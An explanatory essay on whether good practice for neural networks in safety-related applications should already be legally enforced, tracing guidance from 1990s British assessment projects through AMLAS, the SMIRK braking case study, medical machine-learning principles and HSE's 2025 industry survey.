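# Should Good Practice for Neural Networks in Safety-Related Uses Already Be Enforced?

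## What does the question mean, and how old is it?

Neural networks are computer programs that turn inputs into outputs using a mathematical function fitted to examples. Engineers use them to detect pedestrians in front of vehicles, mark suspicious areas on medical scans, guide machines and advise the operators of industrial plants. In some of these uses, a wrong output can injure or kill someone. Since the 1990s, researchers, assessors and public bodies have written down steps that make such failures less likely, including collecting data that represent the task, testing on cases outside the training data, keeping records and monitoring the network in service. Much of this was advice. Some people think the law should have made it compulsory by now, while others think that methods, standards and ways of checking are not yet settled enough for binding rules.

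The dispute concerns safety-related applications, meaning uses in which a wrong or missing output can contribute to injury, death or serious damage. One early British application was an alarm monitor that a small firm, Neural Solutions Ltd, developed for hospital intensive care units. The trade news service Tech Monitor reported that it was meant to reduce the number of false alarms. Doctors and nurses still treat the patient, but if such a monitor suppresses a true alarm, the missing output has contributed to any harm that results. Technical guidance from the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, also treats the human operator as part of a control system. A network that only gives advice can therefore be safety-related.

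### A function fitted to examples

The most common network of the 1990s, the multi-layer perceptron, has three layers of nodes. The input nodes hold measurements. Each hidden node multiplies every input by a number called a weight, adds up the products and passes the sum through a fixed curve. The output nodes combine the hidden results in a similar way. The network is a function y = f(x; w), where x is the inputs, w is all the weights and y is the outputs. The developer chooses the general form of f, but the values of w determine what the network computes.

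Training sets those values. The developer collects pairs (xₙ, tₙ), where tₙ is the correct answer for input xₙ, and runs a procedure that searches for weights with a small total error, for example

E(w) = Σₙ (f(xₙ; w) − tₙ)².

The search can stop at a local minimum, a set of weights that is better than all its close neighbours but worse than some set further away. The function can also overfit, reproducing the noise in the training examples and then doing badly on new ones. Training on the same data from different random starting weights can produce different networks.

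In *Practical Assessment of Neural Network Applications*, Nabney, Paven and colleagues use a marine engine to contrast neural network development with ordinary programming. A conventional engineer writes equations for the engine's physics and programs software to solve them, in principle without ever needing an actual engine. A neural network developer takes measurements from a running engine and adjusts a general model until it reproduces the relationships in the data. The software that does the adjusting is the same for an engine as for a brain scan. Nabney and colleagues compare this software to a compiler, the tool that translates a programmer's text into machine code, and the finished weights to the machine code. An assessor can check the training software by existing methods, but the weights are more difficult to check because people find them far harder to interpret than source code.

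Training examples tightly constrain the function a network learns where they lie close together, but barely constrain it where they are sparse. The network's output in sparse regions is therefore unreliable, even though it looks like any other output.

### What this does to functional safety

Functional safety is the part of safety that depends on a control or protection system working correctly. Brazendale, a specialist in safety-related control systems at HSE, describes random hardware failures in such systems, which come from physical faults such as wear. Software does not wear out, but it can fail because of mistakes people made in specifying, designing or writing it, which are present from the start. Safety engineers therefore control how people produce software. They write down each safety requirement, trace it through the design to the lines of code that meet it, and trace each line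 back to its requirement.

IEC 61508, the general international standard for electrical, electronic and programmable safety systems, builds on this discipline. Putzer and Wozniak (2020) explain in *A Structured Approach to Trustworthy Autonomous/Cognitive Systems* that, under the standard, the developer follows a prescribed safety lifecycle to produce a safety case and supplies it with the product. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use.

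A neural network breaks the trace at both ends. At the start, nobody can write a precise functional specification, since people tend to choose a network when they cannot state the rules for the task. The training data replace much of the specification. At the other end, no single weight corresponds to a requirement, because the behaviour of a typical network depends on many weights at once. Networks also fit IEC 61508 poorly because, as Putzer and Wozniak note, the standard deals with risks from malfunction and does not cover the intended performance. A network can misclassify a pedestrian as a shadow even when it runs exactly as its developers built it, on hardware without a fault.

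The standard grades safety functions by safety integrity level (SIL), which limits how often a function may fail. For functions that act only on demand, such as an emergency shutdown triggered by dangerous pressure, the measure is the average probability that the function fails when needed.

| Level | Average probability of failure on demand | In words |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10 |
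| SIL 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000 |
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10,000 |

Functions that work continuously, such as steering, have a separate scale in failures per hour. In both cases the limit applies to the whole safety function, from sensor to actuator, so a network inside it is allowed only part of the total.

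Neural networks seem to suit this scheme fairly well. Nabney and colleagues observe that any assessment of a network has to be statistical, and that safety cases usually limit the probability of failure anyway. But a network's error rate on a test set equals its failure rate in service only if the test set resembles the data it meets in service. Nabney and colleagues left integrity levels to later work.

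### From advice to compulsion

Voluntary guidance is the mildest form of pressure. A department, company or professional body publishes advice, and developers face no penalty for ignoring it. A current example is *The Application of Artificial Intelligence in Functional Safety*, which the Institution of Engineering and Technology (IET) addresses to senior managers without specialist knowledge.

An informative report carries more authority, because a standards body issues it after its committees have agreed on the text. It still contains no requirements, so a developer cannot claim to conform to it. A company that claims conformity to a normative standard has to meet the standard's requirements, but no company has to make that claim unless a customer writes it into a contract. Such standards can still shape what companies do. Putzer and Wozniak point out that they supply guidelines and best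 practices even where the law requires no certification.

A standard carries more weight when the law backs it. In the European Union, those who follow a harmonised standard are presumed to have met the matching legal requirement. A maker may use another method, but must then show that it meets the same requirement. British safety law has a similar effect through a general duty to reduce risks as low as is reasonably practicable. Under that duty, HSE (2025) expects the company responsible for a risk to demonstrate that the good practice it relies on is relevant and up to date. HSE adds that good practice may change, and that new technology may make a higher standard reasonably practicable. A practice can therefore gain legal weight in Britain even if no statute mentions neural networks, though it is still unsettled which practices count.

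Approval before sale is stricter still, since a regulator can keep the product off the market. *AI applied in healthcare*, from the university wiki Aprendis, describes the American routes for medical devices that use AI. High-risk devices need premarket approval with extensive clinical evidence, while makers can sell other devices by showing that they are substantially equivalent to one already legally on sale.

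Liability applies after harm has occurred, through damages or prosecution. It doesn't require a standard, although a court may consult standards when deciding what a careful maker would have done. The people who approve a product can also be liable. In *Validation and Verification of Embedded Neural Systems*, a master's thesis written for the British assessment company Lloyd's Register, Paven (1996) warned that the company could be liable if a system failed under the conditions for which the company had certified it.

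Enforcement means making a practice compulsory, with refusal of approval, recall, fines or prosecution for those who ignore it. Guidance, informative reports and standards without legal backing are not enforcement, however widely engineers respect them. Older papers may use the word differently. When Kurd and Kelly wrote in *Establishing Safety Criteria for Artificial Neural Networks* (2003) that criteria "if enforced" would help to justify the safety of networks, they meant limits that a designer builds into a network's behaviour, not penalties for the designer.

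### What "overdue" claims

Nobody set a deadline for rules on neural networks, so the claim that the rules are overdue has to rest on other grounds.

The claim that good practice should already be enforced assumes that engineers know which practices reduce risk, since a law is not overdue if nobody knew how to comply with it. The case for a law also depends on how many developers do not follow those practices and what they build. If developers already follow them voluntarily, a law adds paperwork and little safety. Without a record of injuries caused by neglect, or of near misses too frequent to put down to chance, the claim rests on prediction.

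Enforcement also requires someone who can check compliance. An inspector who cannot distinguish a well-built network from a badly built one with good documents will end up enforcing only the documentation requirements. Enforcement is justified only if waiting would do more harm than acting. Delay allows injuries that a rule would have prevented, but early rules can entrench poor methods or keep out a network that would have been safer than the system it was to replace.

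The answer may differ between practices. A record of where the training data came from is easy to require and inspect, but proof that a network fails less than once in 10,000 demands is not. Someone could therefore consistently think that the record should already be compulsory but that it is too early to require the proof. The word "already" adds the condition that the grounds for a rule have existed for some years, so the answer depends partly on how long engineers have known what to do.

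### Guidelines and reports, 1994 to 2003

The British government began by promoting neural computing. Tech Monitor reported that the Department of Trade and Industry put £5.75 million into a three-year programme to make companies aware of the technology. The consultants Touche Ross managed the programme, which included workshops, exhibitions, a telephone hotline, reference literature and six clubs in which users and suppliers would develop pilot applications. The department's research, also reported by Tech Monitor, found that almost 70% of the country's leading companies were either investigating neural computing or developing applications, although most existing applications were still in defence or university research.

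A British government department was already using the words "best practice" about neural networks in 1994, when it issued its *Best Practice Guidelines for Neural Computing Applications*. Nabney and colleagues later cited the guidelines for the estimate that collecting and preparing data can take up to 40% of development time. The document was guidance, and its title covers neural computing applications of every kind. It is evidence that people had begun to agree on how to build a network that works, but weaker evidence that they knew how to show that one was safe.

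Safety engineers were less confident. In *Safety critical neural networks*, Morgan and Austin (1995) reported a lack of trusted techniques that would allow networks into safety-critical systems. They largely blamed the difficulty of specification. Conventional software had formal methods, which describe a program in mathematical terms, and well-established informal ones, but neural networks had no method for writing a specification that was "not open to misinterpretation". Nor could an engineer easily divide a network into useful smaller parts and examine each in turn, as with a complicated program. Morgan and Austin thought existing verification methods were unlikely to succeed, because people apply networks to problems that resist exact description, and that more complete testing might have to take their place. They held this view even though a network is simple compared with most software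 and suitable statistical methods exist, which could make conformance seem fairly easy to prove once there was a specification method.

Putzer and Wozniak describe another proposal, from 1996, in which Morgan and others suggested certifying the process of training a network instead of the network itself. The proposal came with questions that a future standard should answer.

Lloyd's Register, which had certified ships since the eighteenth century and by the 1990s also assessed software, commissioned Aston University to find a way of assessing neural networks. The project was planned to last three years. The company's motives were partly commercial. Paven's thesis, which came out of the first year, describes a potential new market and the advantage of reaching it before competitors. The thesis also states that there was no established method for validating and verifying systems that contained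 neural networks.

Paven worked from the 1995 draft of what became IEC 61508 and treated the network as the software part of a safety-related system. Under his rules for good practice, developers should train from several random starting points, keep the test data untouched until the testing stage, and record the random numbers so that others can reproduce the result. They should also check each assumption about noise in the data. A classifier should be able to answer "I do not know" in doubtful cases, where the application leaves time for a person to step in. In service, a monitor should check whether incoming data still resemble the training data. Anyone copying a network to a second site should first make sure that conditions there are the same, and retrain and retest the network if in doubt.

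The project used these rules to derive guidelines for assessors, who would check both how a team had developed a network and how the network had performed in tests. Neither check was sufficient alone. The project then tried the guidelines on two applications, and Nabney and colleagues reported the results in 1997.

Questar, which Oxford University had developed with Oxford Instruments to detect sleep disorders, was the more mature of the two products. It reads the electrical activity of the brain and scores wakefulness every second. It analysed one night in ten seconds, while a specialist working by hand in 30-second steps needed about an hour. The assessors praised the testing, which included 7,200 test samples and trials under clinical conditions. They also found that the team had set performance targets only at the end of the project, and that nobody had asked clinicians how serious each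 kind of mistake would be or analysed the effect of different recording machines. Questar tended to classify unfamiliar signals as "wakefulness". The developers knew of this weakness, yet the working system had no monitor for unfamiliar data, and clinicians were already using it as a diagnostic aid.

The other application was a prototype for engine management, which Aston was developing with the manufacturer SAGEM. Engine controllers look up ignition timing and fuel volume in tables and estimate the values between measured points. The network was meant to replace those estimates with smoother ones. The assessors found that the performance requirements were neither fully detailed nor ranked by priority, and that some design features were hard to trace to the specification. The team had also assumed a standard form of noise without checking whether the data fitted it.

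Nabney and colleagues nevertheless argued that if a team develops a network methodically and tests it properly, an assessor should be able to verify it about as effectively as conventional software. Formal proof of correctness is generally impractical for either. They blamed the neglect of documents, specifications and assumptions on the youth of the technology, the number of academics among the developers, and the lack of any standard defining what a network's specification should contain. Like Paven, they called for standardisation.

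Two trials are weak evidence for the general claim. The engine project had shown its feasibility only on a sub-problem, and Questar advised clinicians about sleep. Neither tested what an assessor would need for a system that acts by itself within a fraction of a second. The findings about neglect seem more robust, since by the same account the engineers in charge were among the country's leading developers. If they did not set targets or check their assumptions, other teams are unlikely to have done better without being asked.

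By its own account, the project also left much unfinished. It had few, if any, useful tests for the quality of a data set. For some rules of good practice, there was no standard way to measure whether a developer had applied them, so the assessor relied on rules of thumb. Nabney and colleagues thought this undesirable at the highest levels of integrity, though they noted that guidelines for conventional vehicle software tolerated it too. The project did not cover networks that directly control a machine. In the second year, Fischer worked on data quality and on how to construct a safety case in *Validation and Verification of Embedded Neural Systems* (1997). He warned that clear-cut rules for judging a data set would not always be found. His thesis contained no new case studies, for lack of time.

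A more ordinary obstacle to wide adoption was that the guidelines were confidential. Paven left them out of his thesis for that reason, and Fischer printed only the sections he had revised. A legislator can hardly require an industry to follow private guidelines, even if a company can apply them to its own clients.

Industrial interest continued. Lennox (2001), in *Industrial application of neural networks*, summarised a two-year investigation of process monitoring and control with 24 companies based in Britain. The rail industry completed its own study, RSSB's *The use of neural networks in the rail industry*, in 2003. HSE published Paulo Lisboa's report, *Industrial use of safety-related artificial neural networks*, in 2001. Kurd and Kelly describe it as an extensive review of the areas in which industry used such networks. The national safety regulator was therefore considering the subject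 by then, though a review of use falls well short of a demand for enforcement.

Two years later, Kurd and Kelly, also at York, were more pessimistic about the state of the art. They found a "complete absence of analytical certification methods" and reported that networks in safety-critical work typically had only an advisory role, because nobody had produced a convincing safety argument for any other. They disagreed with the Lloyd's Register project about what should count as evidence. Nabney and colleagues thought a controlled process and good tests could be enough, but Kurd and Kelly also wanted analysis, meaning an account of how the inside of the network produces its behaviour. They pointed to the British defence standard for safety-related software, which expected arguments of both kinds. They thought estimates of uncertainty in the output, on which the Aston group had relied, might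 help but still left the network a black box.

Kurd and Kelly proposed four criteria. The network should represent the intended function, or a part of it with hazards that engineers can identify and control. Its behaviour should be predictable and repeatable, so that new learning does not spoil what was correct before. It should tolerate faulty inputs, though they made this criterion optional because it depends on the application. It should never produce a hazardous output, whatever the input. They admitted that meeting the criteria might reduce the performance that made networks attractive. For example, a developer might have to forbid any learning after installation. The criteria describe what an assessor would like to know, but Kurd and Kelly left the detailed arguments and evidence for later.

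Restricting networks to giving advice was itself a kind of good practice, and for a long time perhaps the most important one. Kurd and Kelly (2005), in *Using Safety Critical Artificial Neural Networks in Gas Turbine Aero-Engine Control*, tried to go beyond it with a constrained network built from readable rules. The general caution lasted much longer. Putzer and Wozniak recall that engineers traditionally thought it best not to use machine learning for safety-relevant tasks at all, and cite a 2015 study that judged neural networks unsuitable for vehicles with electronic steering and braking. In 2019 Hessami and Sutherland, in *Potential Methods to Enhance Safety within Neural Network Based Systems*, wrote that proving such systems acceptably safe was still considered impossible under the state of the art. They noted that networks were by then already used in safety-critical decisions, including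 in autonomous vehicles. HSE has since returned to the subject with a study of AI across the industries it regulates. Chambers expects the study to feed into HSE's continuing work on an approach to AI.

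## What does good practice consist of?

Since 2020, engineers have joined the scattered rules of the 1990s into complete sequences of steps. Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021) published one of the most detailed, *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, at the University of York, where Kurd and Kelly had written their criteria. It divides the work into six stages that run alongside the development of a network, and each stage produces evidence and the matching part of a safety case. Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2023) then took one system through all six stages in *Ergo, SMIRK is safe*.

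That system, SMIRK, brakes automatically for pedestrians and exists only in a driving simulator. Swedish research institutes and engineering companies built it as a demonstration and published the code, the data and the safety case. Its radar tracks objects ahead of the car. If an object is less than four seconds from a collision, SMIRK passes the latest camera image to a neural network with about 7.5 million parameters, which draws a box around any pedestrian it detects. A second network, the out-of-distribution detector, checks whether the contents of the box resemble the training data. A few fixed rules then reject physical impossibilities, such as a flying pedestrian. If the object passes every check, the car brakes at full power.

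### Hazards, requirements and operating domain

Good practice starts with a hazard analysis, in which a team lists the ways the whole system could injure someone and traces how the network could contribute to each. A team that skips this step will probably train the network to make as few errors as possible, even though some errors are far more dangerous than others. Hawkins and colleagues give the example of a 40 mph speed sign. Reading it as 70 is a much worse mistake than reading it as 30, but each adds one to a simple error count.

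SMIRK's developers identified two hazards in a workshop. The system could miss a pedestrian, with a high risk of death, though the driver could still brake. It could also brake hard when no pedestrian was there, which the team called ghost braking. This can also be fatal, and the driver has no chance to counteract it.

The team then turns the hazards into measurable requirements for the network. This step guards against what Hawkins and colleagues call a "semantic gap", the difference between what people want from the network and what they manage to write down. Morgan and Austin described the same specification problem in 1995. AMLAS narrows the task to the outputs that affect safety and has experts review the result or try it in simulation, though this does not remove the problem.

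SMIRK was meant to brake if and only if the car was about to hit a pedestrian, and the team turned this aim into numerical requirements. Within 80 metres, the network had to detect pedestrians with 93% accuracy, locate them to within 50 centimetres and make no more than one false detection per 1,000 images. Within 50 metres, it could miss no more than 7% of pedestrians. It also had to work for pedestrians of any size or appearance, in any upright pose.

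The source of these numbers is a weak point. The 93% came from an illustrative example in the York guidance. Borg and colleagues checked that it was workable for SMIRK, first in a feasibility study and later in system tests, but did not calculate it from a tolerable rate of injury. AMLAS does not help here because it assumes that domain experts or regulators have already decided what risk is acceptable.

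Next, the team describes the operating domain, so that nobody relies on the network in conditions that the evidence does not cover. SMIRK's domain is a single-lane asphalt road through open country, in clear daylight, at up to 70 km/h, with no other traffic and at most one pedestrian. Its requirements do not cover someone lying on the road. Even for such a narrow domain, the safety case needed 34 items of evidence and argument.

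A network can also end up outside its operating domain even if it is still used in the same place. Hawkins and colleagues mention networks that predicted deaths among intensive care patients with COVID-19. The predictions were highly sensitive to each hospital's criteria for admitting patients to intensive care, and those criteria varied with demand and capacity.

### Data

AMLAS has the team write requirements for the data as well, under four headings: relevance, completeness, balance and accuracy.

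Irrelevant data can teach a network features that it will not meet in use. A system for British hospitals, for example, should not learn from X-rays taken on machines that process images differently from British ones. Data can also be incomplete, because the number of combinations to cover grows quickly. Hawkins and colleagues describe a network that recognises 43 road signs at seven times of day, in seven kinds of weather and at eight levels of obstruction, which makes 43 × 7 × 7 × 8 = 16,856 combinations. Few teams can collect examples of every combination, so AMLAS requires teams to identify the missing ones and explain why the gaps are tolerable.

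Unbalanced data can hide poor performance for a group of people. DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, reported very high accuracy for a network that detects acute kidney failure, but 93.6% of the patients in its training data were men. Inaccurate data usually means wrong labels. In a study of retinal images that Hawkins and colleagues cite, researchers first labelled images by a majority vote of three specialists, then had the same specialists settle the labels by adjudication. The same model made 30% fewer errors with the adjudicated labels. Part of the gain may have come from more accurate scoring, since errors are also counted by comparing the model's output with the labels.

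The SMIRK team generated its data with a script that simulated 4,928 scenes with a pedestrian, varying the speed, direction and distance, and 100 scenes with a simple shape such as a cone or a cube. The script used eight human figures equally often: four men, three women and one child. These proportions roughly match those in fatal Swedish pedestrian accidents, but the team included a larger share of women to reduce bias.

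Simulated data are cheap to produce and have exact labels, but they contain only what someone puts in. Borg and colleagues found this especially limiting for negative examples, the images that teach a network what is not a pedestrian. SMIRK's developers had a handful of geometric shapes for this purpose, whereas real roads supply dogs, bins and blowing plastic bags.

The team splits the data into three sets. Developers train and tune networks on the first set and test the candidates on the second. A separate team uses the third set, the verification data, to check the finished network, and the developers never see it. The split guards against data leakage, in which information from the test data gets into development and makes the test score too high.

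Leakage can occur even when a team is careful. Suppose a team trains 20 networks that each fail on 5% of inputs and tests all of them on the same 1,000 examples. The measured error rates will vary by chance, with a standard deviation of √(0.05 × 0.95 / 1,000), or about 0.7 percentage points. If the networks err independently, the lowest of the 20 measured rates will be about 3.7% on average. A team that chooses that network and reports its score will understate the failure rate by about a quarter.

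Near-duplicate images can also leak between training and verification data. SMIRK's camera takes ten images a second, so neighbouring images are almost identical. The team therefore kept each sequence together when it divided its development data. It also used different human figures in the two sets. The network trained on a man in casual clothes, a businessman and a woman in business-casual clothes, while the verification data contained a businesswoman, a child and a male construction worker. This introduced a mild distribution shift into the verification.

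### Training and verification

The main danger during training is overfitting. Developers can reduce it by holding back part of the development data, stopping when the results on that part no longer improve, or penalising unnecessary complexity. AMLAS also requires a log of the important choices, so an assessor can see why the team preferred one network to another.

SMIRK's choice of a confidence threshold shows why tuning data cannot also serve as test data. The network gives each detection a confidence score, and the team set the threshold for counting a detection at 0.448. This kept false detections on the held-back development images at the permitted 0.1%, but the rate was 0.42% on the internal test data and 0.21% on the verification data. The development data had included only cylinders as false targets. Cones and spheres caused false detections in the internal test, and pyramids did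 in the verification. If the team had relied on its tuning data, it would have reported that the network met the requirement, when the rate on new data was two to four times the limit.

Unlike ordinary testing, verification uses data collected by people who are trying to make the network fail. Hawkins and colleagues suggest testing it with rare combinations, such as fog, rain and ice together with a vehicle on the wrong side of the road, and with altered inputs, such as increasingly blurred images. They want these cases hidden from developers, who could otherwise train the network to pass those examples without fixing the general weakness. AMLAS also allows mathematical proof that small changes to an input leave the output unchanged, though such a proof may reveal little about how the network performs in rain.

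For SMIRK, engineers from a company that had taken no part in building the network ran it on 208,884 verification images. They counted a detection as correct if the predicted box P and the true box T overlapped enough:

area(P ∩ T) / area(P ∪ T) ≥ 0.5.

| Measure on verification data | Limit in the test | Network alone | Network with detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct detections, as a share of images within 80 m | at least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
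| Missed pedestrians, as a share of images within 50 m | at most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False detections, as a share of images within 80 m | at most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Five-image sequences with two or more misses, within 80 m | at most 3% | 0.13% | 2.3% |

The engineers also examined groups of images separately, which revealed two weaknesses that the overall figures do not show. Without the detector, the network found only 84% of pedestrians who were entering or leaving the camera's view. It did well on children within 80 metres but much worse beyond that distance, where a child fills only a few pixels.

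SMIRK's test results do not meet its requirement for five-image sequences, although Borg and colleagues concluded that it met all its requirements. The written requirement allows the network to miss the pedestrian more than once in at most 1% of sequences, but the test allowed 3%. With the detector switched on, SMIRK did so in 2.3% of sequences, which passes the test but breaks the requirement. An assessor with no knowledge of neural networks could find the mismatch between the two limits by comparing two documents.

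### Integration and the run-time monitor

A network that passes its own tests can still fail inside a system, because the final hardware may be slower or the sensors may deliver different data. The move from development to the final system is a central subject of *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024), a joint report by the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) and Daedalean, a Swiss company that develops flight control software. Engineers often alter a trained network to fit the onboard computer, and they then need to show that it still performs as it did in development.

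SMIRK's integration tests used the complete simulated car. From 2,430 possible combinations of pedestrian, speed, angle and distance, the team chose 25 that together covered every pair of conditions. SMIRK braked at the first possible moment in all 25 and avoided a collision in 23. In one of the two collisions, the pedestrian started 20 metres away and ran towards a car travelling at 16 metres per second, which barely slowed before impact. In the other, the car slowed from 11 to about 3 metres per second before impact. The network recognised the pedestrian both times, but the car did not have enough room to stop. A network's error rate is therefore a poor guide to the number of collisions.

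The surrounding system can also make up for errors. Hawkins and colleagues point out that people do not vanish, so a car can ignore a pedestrian's disappearance for a few frames.

These tests were less independent than the verification of the network, because four of the 25 scenarios used the businessman from the training data. The radar was also simplified, with every pedestrian given the same signature and every shape given the signature of a sphere. Borg and colleagues accept that more realistic signatures might have changed the results.

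A run-time monitor guards against distribution shift after the tests are over. SMIRK's detector is an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then tries to rebuild it. It learns to do this on the training images, so it should rebuild similar images well and unfamiliar ones badly. For an image x with n values and its reconstruction x′, the error is

e(x) = (1/n) Σᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)².

If e(x) exceeds 0.004, SMIRK treats the object as unfamiliar and does not brake for it.

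The detector rejected every geometric shape in the verification data and brought false detections well below the limit. However, it also rejected people, and the number of images with a missed pedestrian within 50 metres rose from 165 to 2,927. About nine in ten of the extra misses across all distances involved the construction worker, for whom misses rose from 54 to 2,600. He presumably looked too different from the three people in the training data. A braking system needs to detect construction workers because they are among the people most likely to be standing in the road.

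SMIRK could make such a mistake worse, because it permanently ignores an object after rejecting it once. This did not happen in the 25 simulated scenarios, four of which included the construction worker. The team also had to disable the detector within ten metres, where it could not reliably tell cylinders from people.

Whether a monitor makes a system safer depends on what the system does when the monitor raises an alarm. SMIRK responds by not braking, which prevents ghost braking but makes the car more likely to hit someone. Other systems have better options. Hawkins and colleagues describe a self-driving car that measures the light level and hands control to the driver if it becomes too dark for the network.

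### Release and updates

After release, the world and the network can change. AMLAS requires developers to predict how the network will go wrong, to check its outputs and assumptions throughout its use, and to repeat the deployment stage for every update. Without these controls, performance can decline unnoticed, or an update can fix one fault and introduce another. SMIRK provides no evidence about this part of good practice because no drivers use it.

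Concern about liability is one obstacle to keeping good records. The industrial partners were so worried about it that the project largely removed the information about who had contributed what.

Medical regulators have paid more attention to the period after release. The International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), through which national regulators coordinate their work, issued ten principles in *Good machine learning practice for medical device development* (2025). The last principle covers monitoring in real use and the risks of retraining, including overfitting, bias and drift in the data. Under the principles, the manufacturer should also tell users when it changes the device and give them a way to report concerns.

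### Three versions compared

The principles are older than the 2025 document. The American, Canadian and British regulators published *Good machine learning practice for medical device development* (MHRA, 2021) in October 2021. In *IMDRF finalizes good machine learning practice, software risk documents*, Al-Faruque and Mezher (2025) describe the two lists as practically identical. Regulators from more countries have therefore adopted the principles, but the content changed little in more than three years.

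EASA and Daedalean published their own sequence in 2020. Safety engineers traditionally draw development as a V, with requirements and design descending on the left and the matching tests rising on the right. EASA and Daedalean added a second V for data and learning, making a W with nine steps. The team chooses its performance measures and its method of selecting a network before training starts, so that it can't later pick a measure that makes the network look good. Questar's developers would have failed at this step, because they set their performance targets only at the end of the project.

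| | AMLAS | W-shaped process | Good Machine Learning Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Origin | University researchers | Aviation regulator and a software company | Medical device regulators |
| Form | Six stages with required evidence and patterns for the safety case | Nine steps added to ordinary aviation development | Ten short principles |
| Particular strength | Tracing evidence back to hazards | Preserving performance on the final hardware | Use by people, and changes after release |
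| Independent check | Verification data hidden from developers | Final check that the team chose and used data correctly | Test data independent of training data, with outside validation in proportion to risk |

All three start from the intended use. They require the developer to use data that represent it, keep test data separate from training data, and deal with inputs unlike those in training. An engineer who followed any one of them would therefore do much of what the others require.

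AMLAS and the medical principles differ most in how they treat the people who use the system. AMLAS takes account of the human operator when it allocates safety requirements, but otherwise concentrates on the network. The medical principles call for tests of the doctor and the device together, because a doctor may trust an accurate device too much or misunderstand its output. They also require clear information for users about the device's limits and its performance for different groups of patients. But they are much less specific about evidence, so a manufacturer could claim to follow all ten without producing anything like SMIRK's safety case.

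None of the three documents was written as a binding rule. Hawkins and colleagues offer AMLAS as guidance only, and Cima and colleagues warn that their report creates no expectation of approval. IMDRF describes its medical principles as a call to action for standards bodies and regulators. Neither AMLAS nor the IMDRF principles set a maximum failure rate.

A newer and more detailed draft, IMDRF's *Technical Framework for Artificial Intelligence Life Cycle Management* (2026), follows a medical device from planning to withdrawal from use. It names risks that the ten principles mention only briefly or leave out. For example, a device may get worse because another company has changed a general-purpose model inside it. Doctors may also lose skills after relying on a device for years, a harm that tests before sale may not detect. IMDRF states that the draft is neither regulation nor guidance.

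Paven's 1996 rules already included much of the shared core, such as untouched test data and a monitor for unfamiliar inputs. The recent documents add a clearer path from hazards to data, verification data that developers never see, and more attention to hardware, users and updates. The argument that enforcement is overdue is therefore stronger for the older steps.

### Which steps have measured effects?

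A long list of methods is easy to find. Adler, Akram and colleagues (2019), in *Hardening of Artificial Neural Networks for Use in Safety-Critical Applications*, searched one database of research papers and found 885 candidates. They excluded, among others, papers in which a person made the final decision or a separate safety system could catch the network's errors, and 28 whose full text they could not obtain. From the remaining 43, they extracted ten challenges and 54 methods, ranging from separate data sets to ways of turning a network into readable rules.

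The papers linked 19 methods to verification and validation, but only one to deliberate manipulation of inputs. Every challenge had at least one method, but Adler and colleagues did not examine whether the methods worked well enough. They also wrote that engineers had no generally agreed set of best practices for neural networks. The 54 methods are therefore proposals, and a law requiring all of them would have little basis.

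The evidence for individual steps varies. The retinal study measured the effect of better labels. SMIRK's false detection rate was two to four times higher on new data than on the tuning data, which shows how much a separate test set can reveal. Borg and colleagues also found that their network could not learn to distinguish people from simple shapes until they added images of cylinders to its training data, but they gave no figure for the improvement.

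The case for hazard analysis, a written operating domain, independent verifiers and control of updates rests mostly on expert agreement and on experience with other safety-related systems. Their effect would be hard to measure as a change in error rate, because hazard analysis decides which errors matter. A fair test would compare similar projects with and without these steps. SMIRK does not provide that comparison, because it is a single project whose developers followed AMLAS throughout. When Hawkins and colleagues published AMLAS, they still planned to validate it through case studies.

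Expert agreement can be enough to justify requiring a step that takes little effort and is unlikely to do harm, such as writing down the operating domain. A run-time monitor can do harm. SMIRK's monitor reduced false detections by more than 90% but multiplied missed pedestrians at close range by almost 18, and it would still have satisfied a rule that merely required a monitor. It would be safer to require developers to measure how a monitor affects each hazard before they switch it on.

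## Do developers follow it without being made to?

The evidence on whether developers take these steps voluntarily is patchy. It is best for medical devices, because the American regulator publishes a summary of the evidence for nearly every product it authorises. There is much less of it for vehicles and industrial sites, where researchers mostly have to rely on what companies and engineers tell them.

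### Industries that HSE regulates

The broadest British evidence comes from HSE, in *Understanding How Industry Uses AI in HSE-Regulated Sectors* (Chambers, Anderson and colleagues, 2025). HSE staff added cases they knew of to a database, and people in industry described their own in an anonymous online survey, which HSE distributed mainly through LinkedIn between August and November 2024. The team removed 47 of the 294 entries, including duplicates, complaints about AI and wishes for the future. Of the 247 cases left, 150 came from the survey. They covered 14 sectors, with the most from transport, construction and manufacturing.

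The team sorted the cases with a program that compares the meaning of texts. It sorted about 84% of a sample of 100 cases correctly.

| Main use | Cases | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Health and safety management | 64 | Drafting risk assessments, analysing accident reports |
| Control of plant and equipment | 52 | Steering quarry vehicles, running warehouse forklifts |
| Monitoring of workers and sites | 40 | Spotting missing protective equipment or tired drivers |
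| Maintenance | 9 | Predicting when a machine will fail |
| Other | 82 | No close match to any category |

Chambers and colleagues did not count how many of these uses were safety-related, but some clearly were. On some refuse lorries, AI stops the bin lift from operating while a worker is in the danger zone, so a missed detection could injure someone. Counting every case of control and monitoring as safety-related would give a total of 92, or 37%. That figure is only rough, because it includes systems that just make a process more efficient and leaves out risk assessments drafted by a language model, which could also contribute to an injury if they omit a hazard.

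The survey's one open question about assurance asked how respondents made sure their systems were reliable and unbiased. Some tested systems before use, checked the data, monitored the outputs or kept a backup system without AI. Others brought in a third party, though this was sometimes another part of the same company. Some followed ISO/IEC TR 5469, an informative report on AI and functional safety. Many elements of good practice are in use somewhere in British industry, but Chambers and colleagues do not report how many respondents took each step, so nobody can calculate the rate of uptake from the study.

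The two cases that Chambers and colleagues describe in detail are not reassuring. In one, a company used GPT-4 to write safety documents, which managers then checked, and the entry under assurance is "N/A". In the other, cameras flagged risky behaviour on a site and supervisors reviewed the alerts. Both companies relied on people to catch mistakes, and neither entry mentions a test on independent data. Chambers and colleagues call this reliance prudent but warn that more autonomous systems will need stronger assurance.

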